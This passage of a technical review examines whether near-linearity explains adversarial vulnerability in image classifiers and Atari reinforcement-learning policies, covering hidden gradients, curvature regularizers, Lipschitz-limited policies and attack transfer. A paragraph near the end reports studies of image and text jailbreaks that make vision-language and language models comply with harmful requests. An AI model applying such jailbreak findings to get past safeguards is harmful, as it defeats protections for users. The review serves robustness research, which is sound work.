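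These results show that the loss bends, but it would bend even if the Q-values were linear. Suppose that two actions compete and that noise moves the lead of the better one up or down by 0.5. If the lead is 4, the loss rises by 0.002 on average. If the lead is 0.1, it rises by 0.031. An attack that only just succeeds in changing the action leaves the policy close to a tie, so the two kinds of frame could have different averages even if the Q-values were linear. A clearly negative remainder would mean that the Q-values themselves bend, because with linear Q-values this loss can curve only upwards.

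The detector's step also varies in size. Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen divide it by the length of the gradient, so a frame whose gradient is half as long gets a step twice as long and, if the curvature is the same, a remainder about four times as large. This doesn't harm detection, which only requires attacked frames to look different, but it makes the remainders hard to relate to an attack of fixed size, such as Huang and colleagues' with an ε of 0.001.

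The linearity account depends on how closely the actual change in the lead Q₁ − Q₂ after an FGSM step of that size matches the change predicted from the two slopes. Neither the number of regions along a robot's path nor the remainder of the loss measures this.

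## Whether making a model more or less linear changes its robustness

Measuring trained networks can show whether near-linearity and vulnerability occur together. To find out whether one causes the other, researchers have to change how linear a model is and attack it again. If linearity causes vulnerability, robustness should fall as a model becomes more linear. The best-tested experiments suggest the opposite, but they change other things besides linearity.

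### The interventions of 2014

Goodfellow and colleagues replaced the linear scores of a shallow classifier with radial basis function (RBF) units. An RBF unit stores a pattern μ and gives its class a probability that falls with distance from that pattern, in the simplest case exp(−β‖x − μ‖²). On MNIST, the RBF network misclassified 55.4% of FGSM examples with ε = 0.25, compared with 99.9% for the shallow softmax classifier. Its average confidence was 1.2% on these mistakes and 60.6% on ordinary test images. For the 10,000 images of random noise, it never gave any class a probability above one half.

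Small changes still add up in an RBF unit, but they lower its confidence. Suppose each of 784 pixels differs from the unit's stored pattern by 0.2, and the unit gives a probability of 61%. The squared distance is 784 × 0.2² = 31. If an attack moves every pixel another 0.25 away, the squared distance rises to 159 and the probability falls to 8%. The image is then probably far from every other stored pattern too, so the network misclassifies it with low confidence in every class.

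That is useful only if a system can decline to answer, since more than half of the answers were still wrong. RBF units also generalize poorly, because shifting a digit slightly can move it far from the stored pattern. The deep versions that Goodfellow and colleagues tried had a high error even on their training images, so in 2014 nobody could test a deep network that was both accurate and strongly nonlinear.

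Their other intervention was adversarial training. For logistic regression, its effect is easy to write down. Let the label y be 1 or −1. Ordinary training tries to make y(w·x + b) large, while training on the worst perturbation tries to make

y(w·x + b) − ε‖w‖₁

large. The model has to raise its score relative to its slopes, but it stays exactly linear. A model can thus become more robust without becoming any less linear, as long as the data allow it.

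Half of a maxout network's training loss came from ordinary images and half from FGSM versions of them, which were recomputed as the network changed. This adversarial training reduced the error under FGSM from 89.4% to 17.9%, although the network's average confidence in its remaining mistakes was 81.4%. Training on random noise of the same size hardly helped. Adversarial training also improved accuracy on ordinary digits, reducing the test error of a larger network with 1,600 units per layer from 1.14% to 0.78%.

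Goodfellow and colleagues did not measure whether adversarial training had made their network less linear, and they tested it only with FGSM.

### How a model can hide its gradient

FGSM can fail against a model that isn't robust, because it needs a usable gradient. In the earlier linear example, an attacker can bring the score from 2 to zero by changing each pixel by 0.05. If we multiply all the weights and the constant by ten, the score becomes 20, and the same change still brings it to zero. But the model now gives the correct class a probability of 0.999999998, which a computer using 32-bit numbers rounds to 1. The calculated gradient of the loss is then zero, so FGSM changes nothing. An attacker who used the gradient of the score instead would still succeed.

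*Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, describes three kinds of defence that hide gradients in this way. Some include a step that has no correct gradient, some add randomness so that the gradient keeps changing, and some pass the input through so many stages of computation that the gradient explodes or vanishes. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from a single conference, all of which claimed to resist attackers with full knowledge of the model. Seven relied on hidden gradients, and they developed attacks to get round each kind of defence.

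This weakens the early evidence from nonlinear models. An RBF unit's gradient is close to zero far from its stored pattern. The 55.4% error is therefore a lower limit on what an attacker could achieve, and a stronger attack might have produced a much higher error.

Adversarial training can produce the same illusion if the attack it uses is too weak. In *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019) trained CIFAR-10 networks against PGD with different numbers of steps, then tested them with a much stronger attack that targeted every wrong class and started from 20 random points. The attacks could change each pixel value by at most 8/255.

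| PGD steps during training | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, no attack | 84.42% | 83.67% | 87.70% | 87.20% | 86.78% |
| Accuracy, strong attack | 0.0% | 0.0% | 45.91% | 46.03% | 46.14% |

They also searched around each image for the largest difference between the actual loss and the loss that the gradient predicts. This difference was around 10 for the networks trained with one or two steps, and around 0.1 for those trained with four or more. The first two networks were far more nonlinear than the others and had no robustness. They had learned a jagged loss, so short gradient searches failed to find misclassified images that still existed nearby.

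The drop from 89.4% to 17.9% in 2014 may therefore overstate how robust the maxout network had become, since both its training and its test used single-step attacks. Researchers have tried to standardize the check for hidden gradients with a list of five warning signs. But Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argue in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that a defence can hide its gradient without showing any of these signs.

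### Straighter networks that resist attack

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, measured how adversarial training changes the curvature of the loss. A ReLU network's scores have no curvature inside a linear region, so they compared gradients a finite distance apart. After a few extra rounds of training on attacked images, the loss curved much less around CIFAR-10 test images. This is consistent with the finding that robust DiffAI networks have fewer linear pieces.

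They then attacked the network before and after the extra training, with a limit of 4/255:

| Attack | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 38.0% | 61.0% |
| DeepFool, a multi-step attack | 11.0% | 57.5% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 0.5% | 57.2% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 0.2% | 56.9% |

On the ordinary network, FGSM failed on 38% of images and PGD on almost none. PGD could not do better than FGSM if the loss were linear over a distance of 4/255, so the loss curves enough over that distance to make one gradient a poor guide on many images. After adversarial training, a single step works nearly as well as twenty, which is how the linearity account says a vulnerable network should behave, even though this network is robust.

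Adversarial training might have reduced the curvature merely as a side effect, so Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues reduced it directly. Their method, CURE, takes a trained network and continues training with an added penalty,

‖∇ℓ(x + hz) − ∇ℓ(x)‖²,

where ℓ is the loss, z is the direction of an FGSM step scaled to length 1, and h is a small distance. The penalty is high if the gradient changes along that direction. Unlike adversarial training, CURE doesn't train the network to classify the shifted images correctly. They tested CIFAR-10 networks with 20-step PGD at 8/255:

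| Accuracy | Ordinary training | CURE | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, no attack | 94.9% | 81.2% | 79.4% |
| ResNet-18, attacked | 0.0% | 36.3% | 43.7% |
| WideResNet, no attack | 94.6% | 83.1% | 87.3% |
| WideResNet, attacked | 0.0% | 41.4% | 45.8% |

CURE gave most of the benefit of adversarial training. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, it raised accuracy under attack from 0.9% to 28.4%, while adversarial training reached 33%.

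Hidden gradients do not seem to explain these results. Running PGD for 100 steps lowered the WideResNet's accuracy only from 41.4% to 41.1%, and an attack that used no gradients left it at 44.5%. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues conclude that more linear networks are more robust, contrary to the claim that networks are vulnerable because they are "too linear".

Qin and colleagues reached a similar result by penalizing the remainder, the difference between the loss and its tangent plane. They define

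γ(ε, x) = max over δ of |ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) − δ·∇ℓ(x)|,

where δ can be any perturbation within the max-norm limit ε. During training, they search for the δ with the largest remainder and penalize both that remainder and the predicted change |δ·∇ℓ(x)|. They call this the local linearity regularizer (LLR).

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the best LLR network kept 52.81% accuracy under the strongest attack, compared with 49.79% for adversarial training on the same architecture. On ImageNet at 4/255, LLR kept 47.0% and adversarial training 39.7%, and LLR took 7 hours to train, compared with 36 for adversarial training. LLR gave no advantage at 16/255, where accuracy fell below 8% for every method.

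The LLR penalty also helped where weak adversarial training had failed. A network trained with the LLR penalty and a two-step search kept 44.5% accuracy under the strongest attack, while one trained on two-step attacks kept 0%. With a one-step search, however, the LLR network kept only 1.6%.

These figures are no longer records, but later work has continued to improve robustness by making networks more linear. *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) reports that activation functions with low curvature largely prevent the loss of robustness on new images that often occurs late in adversarial training. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) uses a penalty like Qin and colleagues' to keep adversarial training that uses little computation from collapsing. The failure of Salvatore and colleagues' ordinary CIFAR-10 network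 in 2026 shows that networks still need some kind of special training.

### Steepness and straightness

The conflict with the linearity account is smaller than it looks, because "linear" describes the shape of a response and not its size. A loss that rises in a straight line can rise steeply or hardly at all. Qin and colleagues' basic inequality separates the two:

|ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x)| ≤ |δ·∇ℓ(x)| + γ(ε, x).

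The first term on the right measures steepness, and under a max-norm limit it can be as large as ε‖∇ℓ‖₁, the sum that Goodfellow and colleagues calculated. The second measures how far the loss bends away from a straight line. If both are small, no permitted perturbation can increase the loss much. A network with a small gradient at the image may still be vulnerable, because its loss can bend upwards a short distance away.

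Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues derived a formula that shows the two effects side by side. Suppose the loss has to rise by c before the answer changes, its gradient has length g, and it curves upwards at a rate ν in the direction of the gradient. For a quadratic loss whose greatest curvature lies in that direction, the smallest successful perturbation has length

(g/ν)(√(1 + 2νc/g²) − 1),

which approaches c/g as the curvature approaches zero. With c = 1:

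| Steepness g | Curvature ν | Distance to an error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 4 |

Three of these losses are straight, yet their distances to an error range from 0.5 to 4. Adding curvature at the same steepness shortens the distance, as does making a straight loss steeper. Removing curvature can therefore improve robustness even if the remaining damage comes from a linear sum over many pixels.

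CURE and LLR straighten the loss, which curves even when the scores are linear, and curves more when the scores are steep. In the earlier example, an attack lowered a perfectly linear score from 2 to −1.92. The loss rose from 0.13 to 2.06, but extrapolating from its starting slope gives only 0.59, so a remainder of about 1.46 came from curvature. If the score were still linear and started at 2, but its slopes were ten times smaller, the attack would lower it to 1.61 and the remainder would be about 0.009, roughly 160 times smaller.

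A penalty on the remainder therefore pushes a network towards flatter scores as well as straighter ones. Qin and colleagues prove a version of this for cases where a quadratic approximation of the loss is accurate. If the correct class has probability p and the remainder is at most γ, the predicted change |δ·∇ℓ| is at most √(2γ/p). For p close to 1, a remainder of at most 0.02 limits the predicted change to about 0.2.

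Their experiments support this. On CIFAR-10, penalizing the remainder alone gave 49.38% accuracy under the strongest attack, and adding the explicit penalty on steepness raised it only to 51.13%. The steepness penalty mattered more on ImageNet, where adding it raised accuracy from 41.3% to 47.0%.

These experiments refute the idea that networks need more curvature to resist attack, but they don't refute the argument that many small input changes can add up to a large change in a score. A robust network's loss may be close to linear because its scores barely respond to small perturbations. Isolating the effect of linearity would require changing how much the scores curve while keeping their slopes and margins the same, which neither CURE nor LLR does. *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) doesn't isolate it either, because its most easily computed curvature bound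 applies to networks whose layers are also limited in steepness.

### Policies with a limit on their slope

For policies, Nie, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *Improve Robustness of Reinforcement Learning against Observation Perturbations*, limited steepness through the design of the network. A function is 1-Lipschitz in the max norm if changing every input by at most ε can never change any output by more than ε. They built policies, called SortRL, from units that guarantee this. Each unit adds a constant to each of its inputs, takes the absolute values, sorts them from largest to smallest and computes a weighted sum. The weights are

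1 − ρ, (1 − ρ)ρ, (1 − ρ)ρ², …,

where ρ is at least 0 and below 1. They never add up to more than 1, so the unit can't amplify a max-norm perturbation, and neither can a stack of such units.

Adding constants, taking absolute values, sorting and weighted sums are all piecewise-linear operations, so a SortRL network is as piecewise linear as a ReLU network. It differs in that the ℓ1 norm of its gradient can't exceed 1. Small changes of up to ε in each of the 28,224 inputs still add up, but together they can shift a score by at most ε.

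An attacker could lower the best action's score by up to ε and raise the runner-up's by up to ε, so the action is safe if its lead is more than 2ε. For ε = 5/255, a lead of 0.04 is enough. Nie and colleagues first trained an ordinary agent, then trained the SortRL network to copy its choices while keeping large leads. They attacked the Atari policies with ten-step PGD. RADIAL-DQN, one of their comparisons, uses an ordinary network but penalizes overlap between computed bounds on the Q-values.

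| Game | Agent | Return, no attack | Return, ε = 1/255 | Return, ε = 5/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | DQN | 33.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Freeway | RADIAL-DQN | 33.2 | 33.4 | 29.1 |
| Freeway | SortRL | 33.9 | 33.8 | 33.9 |
| RoadRunner | DQN | 43,390 | 0 | 0 |
| RoadRunner | RADIAL-DQN | 44,495 | 44,445 | 23,820 |
| RoadRunner | SortRL | 43,697 | 44,596 | 40,905 |
| BankHeist | DQN | 1,326 | 30 | 0 |
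| BankHeist | RADIAL-DQN | 1,350 | 1,350 | 1,183 |
| BankHeist | SortRL | 1,324 | 1,326 | 1,318 |

They proved that more than 99.6% of the SortRL agents' actions in these games could not be changed by any perturbation of up to 1/255. Hidden gradients can't explain this result, because the proof depends on the leads and not on an attack. The returns at 5/255 are less certain because they were measured under a gradient attack.

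These agents respond piecewise-linearly to thousands of inputs, yet strongly resist max-norm attacks. Like Tanay and Griffin's linear classifier for half-black images, they show that this form of response doesn't by itself make a model vulnerable. But the experiment also changed the training, in which the SortRL agents copied a teacher and learned to keep large leads, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from the limit on slope. Nie and colleagues blame the fragility of ordinary networks on their "highly non-linear and black-box nature", but their results don't test that explanation.

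The limit made SortRL perform slightly worse than the ordinary agent in two simpler control tasks, MountainCar and LunarLander, when there was no attack.

### What adversarial training changes in Atari policies

Adversarial training may change which perturbations a policy is sensitive to, as well as reduce its sensitivity. In *Investigating Vulnerabilities of Deep Neural Policies*, Korkmaz (2021) compared ordinary Atari agents with agents trained by SA-DDQN, a defence based on the state-adversarial decision process. For each agent, Korkmaz searched for the smallest perturbation that changed the chosen action. The perturbations for the defended agents had less fine detail and more broad, gradual changes in brightness than those for the ordinary agents.

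Korkmaz found that perturbations below 1/255 changed the defended agents' actions, although the defence is meant to provide guarantees at that size. The guarantee covers only frames for which the computed bounds rule out a change of action. Nie and colleagues report that the bounds did this for 60% of a similar agent's actions in RoadRunner, so failures there are unsurprising. In Freeway, however, they report 100%, which is hard to reconcile with Korkmaz's result unless the two agents differed.

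Korkmaz also sets one pixel at a time to zero and records how much value the agent loses if it then picks a different action. This measurement is relevant to accumulation because dividing the ℓ1 norm of the resulting map by its ℓ2 norm shows how widely the sensitivity is spread across pixels. For an 84 × 84 frame, the ratio would be 84 if every pixel mattered equally and 1 if only one pixel mattered.

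| Game | Ordinary agent | Adversarially trained agent |
|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 53.7 | 20.5 |
| BankHeist | 38.4 | 4.9 |
| RoadRunner | 33.1 | 11.3 |
| Pong | 49.8 | 2.0 |

In a linear score, the same ratio of norms, computed on the weights, measures how much more aligned changes move the score than random ones do. The table is therefore evidence that adversarial training leaves an attacker fewer pixels whose effects can add up, though only weak evidence, because blacking out a pixel is a large change and the map does not measure slopes. This interpretation is also in some tension with the finding that the smallest perturbations become broader.

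Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, tested agents on changes that don't depend on the policy, such as blurring the frame, rotating it by a few degrees or shifting it by a pixel or two. Korkmaz concluded that normally trained agents are more robust to such changes than agents trained with SA-DDQN or RADIAL.

The evidence for Korkmaz's conclusion is mixed. At the settings Korkmaz used for BankHeist and Pong, almost every change lowered the scores of all three kinds of agent by at least 80%. The one exception favours adversarial training, as blurring BankHeist lowered the SA-DDQN agent's score by 0.3% and the ordinary agent's by 98%. The better evidence for the conclusion comes from varying the size of the changes. Adding between 3.1 and 20 to the brightness of every pixel made the adversarially trained policy collapse but hardly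 affected the ordinary one.

A linear score shows how a policy can become safer against the worst perturbation and more sensitive to brightness at the same time. With slopes of (3, −3, 3, −3), the worst max-norm attack shifts the score by 12ε, but brightening every input by ε has no effect because the changes cancel. Changing the slopes to (1, 1, 1, 1) leaves the score equally linear and reduces the worst shift to 4ε, but uniform brightening now causes that full shift. If brightness runs from 0 to 255, even the smallest of Korkmaz's brightness changes was also about three times the 1/255 perturbation size for which SA-DDQN has a guarantee.

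### Linear policies for simulated robots

Rajeswaran and colleagues, and later Mania and colleagues, showed that linear policies can solve some simulated locomotion tasks. Such policies would allow a more direct test than any of the Atari experiments. A linear policy multiplies the robot's observations by a fixed matrix of weights, so its gradient is the same at every input and gradient masking can't occur. The formula for the worst perturbation of a linear score is also exact for each component of the action.

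One could train a linear policy and a network to earn the same return on the same robot, then attack both. The linear policy should lose less return if the network's nonlinearity causes the fragility, as Zhang and colleagues and Nie and colleagues suppose, but should do no better if near-linear response is enough to cause it. The attack experiments of Zhang and colleagues, Nie and colleagues, and Korkmaz use only networks, so they don't make this comparison.

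However, such a test would provide little evidence about the effect of high dimension. Walker2d has only 17 inputs, so input changes aligned with the weights of a linear score can have at most √17, or about four, times the effect of random ones. The comparison would also have to measure return, not just changes in the action, because a linear policy that responds weakly can let errors persist in an unstable system.

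## What the transfer of attacks between models and games shows

If many models are vulnerable for the same reason, a perturbation made for one should also harm the others. Goodfellow and colleagues hypothesized that networks trained on the same task all resemble the linear classifier that the same training set would produce. That classifier learns roughly the same weights from different samples of the data, since otherwise it would not work on new images. Networks that resemble it would therefore have similar gradients and similar worst perturbations. They argued that extreme nonlinearity can't easily explain why different networks give the same wrong label to the same altered image.

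### What transfer can show about linearity

Suppose an attacker computes the worst perturbation of a linear score with weights w, which is ε sign(w), and uses it on another linear score with weights v. If the weights in v all have size m, and their signs match those of w on a share p of the n inputs, the second score shifts by

εmn(2p − 1).

In the earlier example with 784 inputs, the full shift was 3.92 and random noise typically produced 0.14. If the signs match on 60% of the inputs, the transferred attack produces 0.78, more than five times as much as noise. With the Atari network's 28,224 inputs, the same 60% match would make the attack about 34 times as strong as noise. In high dimensions, two models need to resemble each other only slightly for attacks to transfer. If the signs match on half the inputs, the transferred attack is no better than noise.

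Near-linearity doesn't produce transfer by itself, because two linear models can have unrelated weights. Transfer doesn't require linearity either. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) considers two networks that compute the same function in different ways internally. Any perturbation of the input has the same effect on both, even if the function is highly nonlinear. Transfer is evidence that models are similar, but it supports the linearity account only if they are similar because both resemble a linear model.

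### The comparison with a linear classifier

To test for that resemblance, Goodfellow and colleagues made adversarial MNIST digits for a deep maxout network and gave them to two shallow models, a linear softmax classifier and an RBF network. Among the images that fooled the maxout network, they counted how often each shallow model chose the same wrong digit.

| Classifier | Chose the maxout network's wrong digit | The same, counting only images that fooled both |
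|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 54.6% | 84.6% |
| RBF | 16.0% | 54.3% |

There are nine wrong digits, so a random guess among them would match 11% of the time. The maxout network and the softmax classifier agree much more often, as one would expect if the deep network resembled a linear one. The two columns together also show that the softmax classifier misclassified about 65% of the images (54.6/84.6) and the RBF network about 29%, whether or not their answers matched the maxout network's.

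The RBF network's 54.3% is harder to interpret because some digits look alike. If an altered 4 is closer to a 9 than to any other digit, most reasonable classifiers that get it wrong will call it a 9, whether or not they are linear. The RBF network also agreed with the softmax classifier on 53.6% of the images that fooled both, and Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that the RBF network behaves partly linearly. The resemblance between digits could explain some of that agreement too. The gap between 84.6% and 54.3% is better evidence for linearity than either figure alone.

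The hypothesis also does not explain why the softmax classifier correctly classified about a third of the images that fooled the maxout network. Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledged that it did not explain all of the maxout network's mistakes, or all of the mistakes that transferred. The test also used handwritten digits, which linear classifiers recognize fairly well. Linear classifiers are much worse at recognizing photographs, so a network that recognizes photographs well is less likely to resemble one.

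Another of their results does not fit the linear account well. Perturbations made for an ordinary maxout network fooled an adversarially trained one on 19.6% of images, while perturbations made from the trained network's own gradient fooled it on 17.9%. If the loss were linear, the network's own gradient would have given the stronger attack. The difference is small, but it suggests that the gradient was a poor guide to the network's weaknesses. In the other direction, perturbations made for the adversarially trained network fooled the ordinary one on 40.9% of images, less than half its error rate on perturbations made from its own gradient. Adversarial training evidently changed the direction in which the network was weakest.

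### From one policy to another

Huang and colleagues attacked each Atari policy with perturbations computed from other policies for the same game, trained with either the same algorithm or a different one. They tried every pairing of the top-scoring policies. Attacks were strongest when they used the target's own gradient, weaker when they used a policy trained with the same algorithm, and weakest when they used a policy trained with a different algorithm. Attacks across algorithms still reduced the return considerably in most games, especially at larger values of ε.

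One would expect this order if policies for the same game share only part of their gradients. But the shared part could come from the game or from the network, because all the policies had the same architecture. The experiment also didn't compare the attacks with random noise, which may cause some of the damage at larger ε.

Under an ℓ1 limit, attacks transferred between algorithms were nearly as effective as direct attacks for most combinations of game and algorithm. These attacks make a few large changes, such as adding a fake ball in Pong, which any competent agent should react to. The attacks that transferred best were therefore those that least resembled a sum of many tiny changes.

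The survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites a similar result by Fan and colleagues, in which attacks designed for DQN also worked against A2C (a close relative of A3C) and PPO policies in strategy games.

### From one game to another

Huang and colleagues claimed transfer only between policies trained on the same task. Korkmaz (2022), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features Across MDPs*, tested whether a direction that harms an agent in one game also harms an agent that plays another. (An MDP is a Markov decision process, here a game.)

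The method takes a single random frame from one game and searches for a very small perturbation that makes the policy choose a different action. It rescales that perturbation to a fixed Euclidean length, keeping its direction, and adds it to every frame of a new episode of the same game or a different one. As a control, Korkmaz chose a length at which Gaussian noise did almost no harm.

The directions came from two attacks. The Carlini–Wagner attack (C&W) searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the action, and the elastic-net attack adds a penalty that concentrates the perturbation on fewer pixels. The targets were agents trained with double DQN. An impact of 0 means the agent scored as well as usual, and 1 means it scored as badly as if it had chosen the worst action in every state. The figures are averages over ten episodes.

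| Game played | Elastic-net, same game | Elastic-net, other game | C&W, same game | C&W, other game | Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BankHeist | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| RoadRunner | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.92 | 0.03 |
| JamesBond | 0.61 | 0.91 | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.04 |
| CrazyClimber | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| TimePilot | 0.52 | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Pong | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.05 |

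With the elastic-net attack, a direction from another game did far more harm than noise in all six games. In three of them, some other game's direction did at least as much harm as the game's own. With C&W, a direction from another game did no more harm than noise in BankHeist, CrazyClimber and TimePilot. The failure to transfer is clearest in CrazyClimber, where the game's own C&W direction did severe harm and the one from another game had no effect.

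In JamesBond, a fixed elastic-net perturbation did more harm than perturbations computed separately for each frame, which had an impact of only 0.10. The fixed perturbation kept pushing the agent towards the same action, so the agent could not jump far enough to clear obstacles, while the per-frame perturbations pushed it towards different actions. Korkmaz found that 71% of changed actions became one particular action in CrazyClimber, compared with 38% in BankHeist, 35% in JamesBond and 19% in TimePilot. In RoadRunner, 28% became one of the two actions that move the player left, whereas an even spread over the game's 18 actions would have given about 11%.

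Korkmaz takes this as evidence that the directions correspond to non-robust features, patterns that are useful but fragile. On this reading, the games contain related non-robust features, and agents learn them whatever their training algorithm. Directions from ordinary agents also harmed agents trained with the SA-DDQN defence. Their impact was 0.40 to 1.00 within a game and 0.24 to 0.66 between games, compared with about 0.06 or less for noise. However, the experiment fixed the Euclidean length of the perturbation, whereas SA-DDQN protects against perturbations with a small max-norm, so the attacks may have been outside the range the defence covers.

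Four variants of double DQN also shared the directions, with impacts of at least 0.97. But Korkmaz compared them only in Pong, where every attack had an impact close to 1, so the comparison could hardly have revealed a difference between the variants.

### What the games might have in common

A linear policy would also shift towards one action. Korkmaz proves this for a policy that scores each action with a weighted sum of the input and picks the action with the highest score. Adding enough of action b's weights to the input raises b's score above the others, provided the actions' weights don't overlap too much. The policy then chooses b in every state where the originally preferred action had a limited lead. A random perturbation of the same length very probably doesn't change the policy's choice.

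Near-linearity could therefore explain why one direction works throughout a game, but not why it also works in another game, where a different network has learned different actions from different frames. If the two networks' gradients were unrelated, a direction from one would work no better than noise against the other. Goodfellow and colleagues' reference classifier can't explain this transfer either, because it depends on a shared training set.

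Non-robust features could explain why attacks transfer. The Atari experiments show that perturbations along these directions harm an agent's performance, but not that the corresponding patterns help it play. Ilyas and colleagues tested this for classifiers by training them on wrongly labelled images, but the Atari experiments include no equivalent test.

A simpler possibility is that the agents share an architecture and see similar kinds of image. Atari games contain small moving objects on plain backgrounds, and convolutional networks trained on them may learn similar early filters. A perturbation that strongly activates those filters could disrupt several agents, even if it were unrelated to good play in any of the games. This would fit the stronger transfer of the elastic-net attack, whose few larger changes might look like small objects. Gaussian noise of the same length is spread over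 the whole frame, so it is not a matched control for such a perturbation. A better control would move the altered pixels to random positions.

Shared architecture and image statistics would explain the available results about as well as shared features would. The results don't favour a shared linear direction over either explanation, although a nearly linear response could make perturbations along any common direction more effective.

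### Attacks from models trained for something else

Attacks can also transfer from models that don't choose actions. *Snooping Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Inkawhich, Chen and Li, 2020) assumes an attacker who can watch an agent and alter its frames but can't play the game. The attacker uses these observations to train a substitute model that predicts the agent's next action, future reward, or only the next frame.

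Inkawhich and colleagues tested DQN and PPO agents on Pong, Breakout, Space Invaders and Seaquest. Small uniform noise considerably harmed their ordinary agents, unlike the mild noise that Kos and Song tested on Pong. They therefore attacked only agents trained with noise, so that any further harm would come from the direction of the attack.

The action predictor produced attacks about as harmful as those from a second agent trained on the game itself. The reward predictor usually needed a larger ε. The next-frame predictor was generally weaker than the action predictor but did about as well in Breakout, where the current frame determines the next one. Inkawhich and colleagues concluded that for attacks to transfer, models need only have similar input gradients, which related tasks can produce even when the models' outputs are completely different.

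Transfer from a model that predicts pictures counts against the idea that two models must resemble the same classifier for attacks to transfer, because such a model has no decision boundary between actions. The two models could still have similar gradients if both respond to the same objects, such as the ball and the paddles. The multi-step attack transferred less well than the single-step attack. This is compatible with a shared direction that one step captures, while later steps fit details specific to the substitute, but it doesn't show that the shared response is linear.

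Zhao, Shumailov and colleagues, in *Blackbox Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents Using Approximated Temporal Information*, had much less success. They trained a sequence-to-sequence model to predict an agent's next action or next ten actions from its past observations and actions. The predictions were more than 80% accurate, but attacks computed from this model often lowered the agent's return only slightly more than Gaussian noise of the same size (L2 norm). This held for DQN, A2C and Rainbow agents on Cartpole, Pong and Space Invaders.

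In Cartpole, the linear formula predicts that attacks will have little advantage over noise, because the agent has only four inputs. That reason can't explain the results in Pong and Space Invaders, which have thousands of inputs. Zhao and colleagues suspected that the attacks pushed the agent into states that the substitute had never observed. The substitute also received the agent's previous actions, so it may have predicted the next action partly by continuing the pattern of earlier ones, without learning which pixels mattered to the agent. Under either explanation, a substitute can predict an agent's behaviour well without being vulnerable in the same directions.

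### Where transfer fails between current models

The clearest failures of transfer come from vision-language models, which take images and text and respond in text. *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (2024) reports a study of more than 40 such models, in which image jailbreaks, images that make a model comply with a harmful request it should refuse, were very hard to transfer. They transferred partially between models that started from identical weights and then received different amounts or kinds of further training, but not between models trained in one stage and models trained in two.

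Gupta and colleagues explain this by distinguishing attacks on a model's input from attacks on its internal representation, the list of numbers that a layer passes on. Suppose the last step of a network is a linear score on a representation with H numbers, and a second network uses the same representation rotated at random. The best attack on the first network's representation then has a typical effect on the second of only about

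√(2/(πH))

of its original strength. For H = 512, that is 3.5%, and it is as likely to help the second network as to harm it. Both final steps are exactly linear, yet the attack doesn't transfer, because the two networks don't share directions.

Perturbations of images transferred among ten CIFAR-10 classifiers that differed only in their random seeds, with little or no loss of strength. Perturbations of the hidden layers worked on the networks they were made for but hardly transferred, except occasionally in the first layer. Similarly, attacks on the internal vectors of language models failed between independently developed models but succeeded among 13 versions of one Llama model that had been further trained in different ways. The average cosine similarity between representations was above 0.9 for those versions and below 0.05 for the independent models.

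In many vision-language models, a projector converts image features into vectors that a language model can read. Gupta and colleagues argue that each projector does this in its own way, so an image behaves more like an internal representation than like an input. Attacks computed directly on the vectors after the projector did transfer, which supports their argument. But all these models take pixels as input, so an image attack fits the definition of a representation attack only loosely. Their text jailbreaks, computed on two models at a time, worked on between 0% and 100% of requests when tested on 14 other models. The successful jailbreaks provide little evidence about linearity because they attack text.

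Transfer is also uneven between recent agents trained by reinforcement learning. The benchmark *ARB4WM* (2026) tested four agents of the Dreamer family, which learn to predict how their surroundings change and train partly on those predictions, on the task of moving a simulated arm to a target. On a scale where 0 is a perfect score under attack and 1 is a score of zero, attacks from one agent reached 0.76 to 0.77 on the three others, while attacks from another reached 0.55 to 0.56. Random noise reached 0.18 to 0.40 across a set of ten tasks, so the transferred attacks probably did more damage than noise, although the two tests don't match exactly.

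How well an attack transferred depended heavily on its source and hardly at all on its target. The agents may share a direction in which they are vulnerable, one that is easier to find in some agents than in others. But all four have the same basic architecture and had the same training budget, so this shared direction need not come from the task.

Defences can also transfer between tasks. *Robustness as a Transferable Skill* (2026) took an update learned by defending a robot policy on one suite of tasks and applied it to policies specialized for two other suites. Under an attack that altered images from two cameras, the update raised the success rate from 22.2% to 87.2% on one suite and from 10.0% to 68.6% on the other. The policies evidently shared a weakness across tasks, but for the update to transfer, their networks must also have been very similar and probably had a common starting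 point.

These failures count against a single set of weak directions common to all domains. Models could still share a mechanism such as near-linearity, since each could be nearly linear but have its own weak directions. Transfer, though, seems to depend on what particular models share, such as their training data, architecture or initial weights.

### An experiment that would separate the explanations

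A test could keep the target policy and the size of the perturbation fixed and vary only the network that supplies the direction. To attack an agent that plays Pong, for example, one could compute directions from these sources:

- a RoadRunner policy with the same architecture;
- the same network trained on RoadRunner frames with random action labels, which leave no useful features to learn;
- a RoadRunner policy with a very different architecture, such as one without convolutions;
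- a linear model trained on Pong frames to predict the Pong agent's actions.

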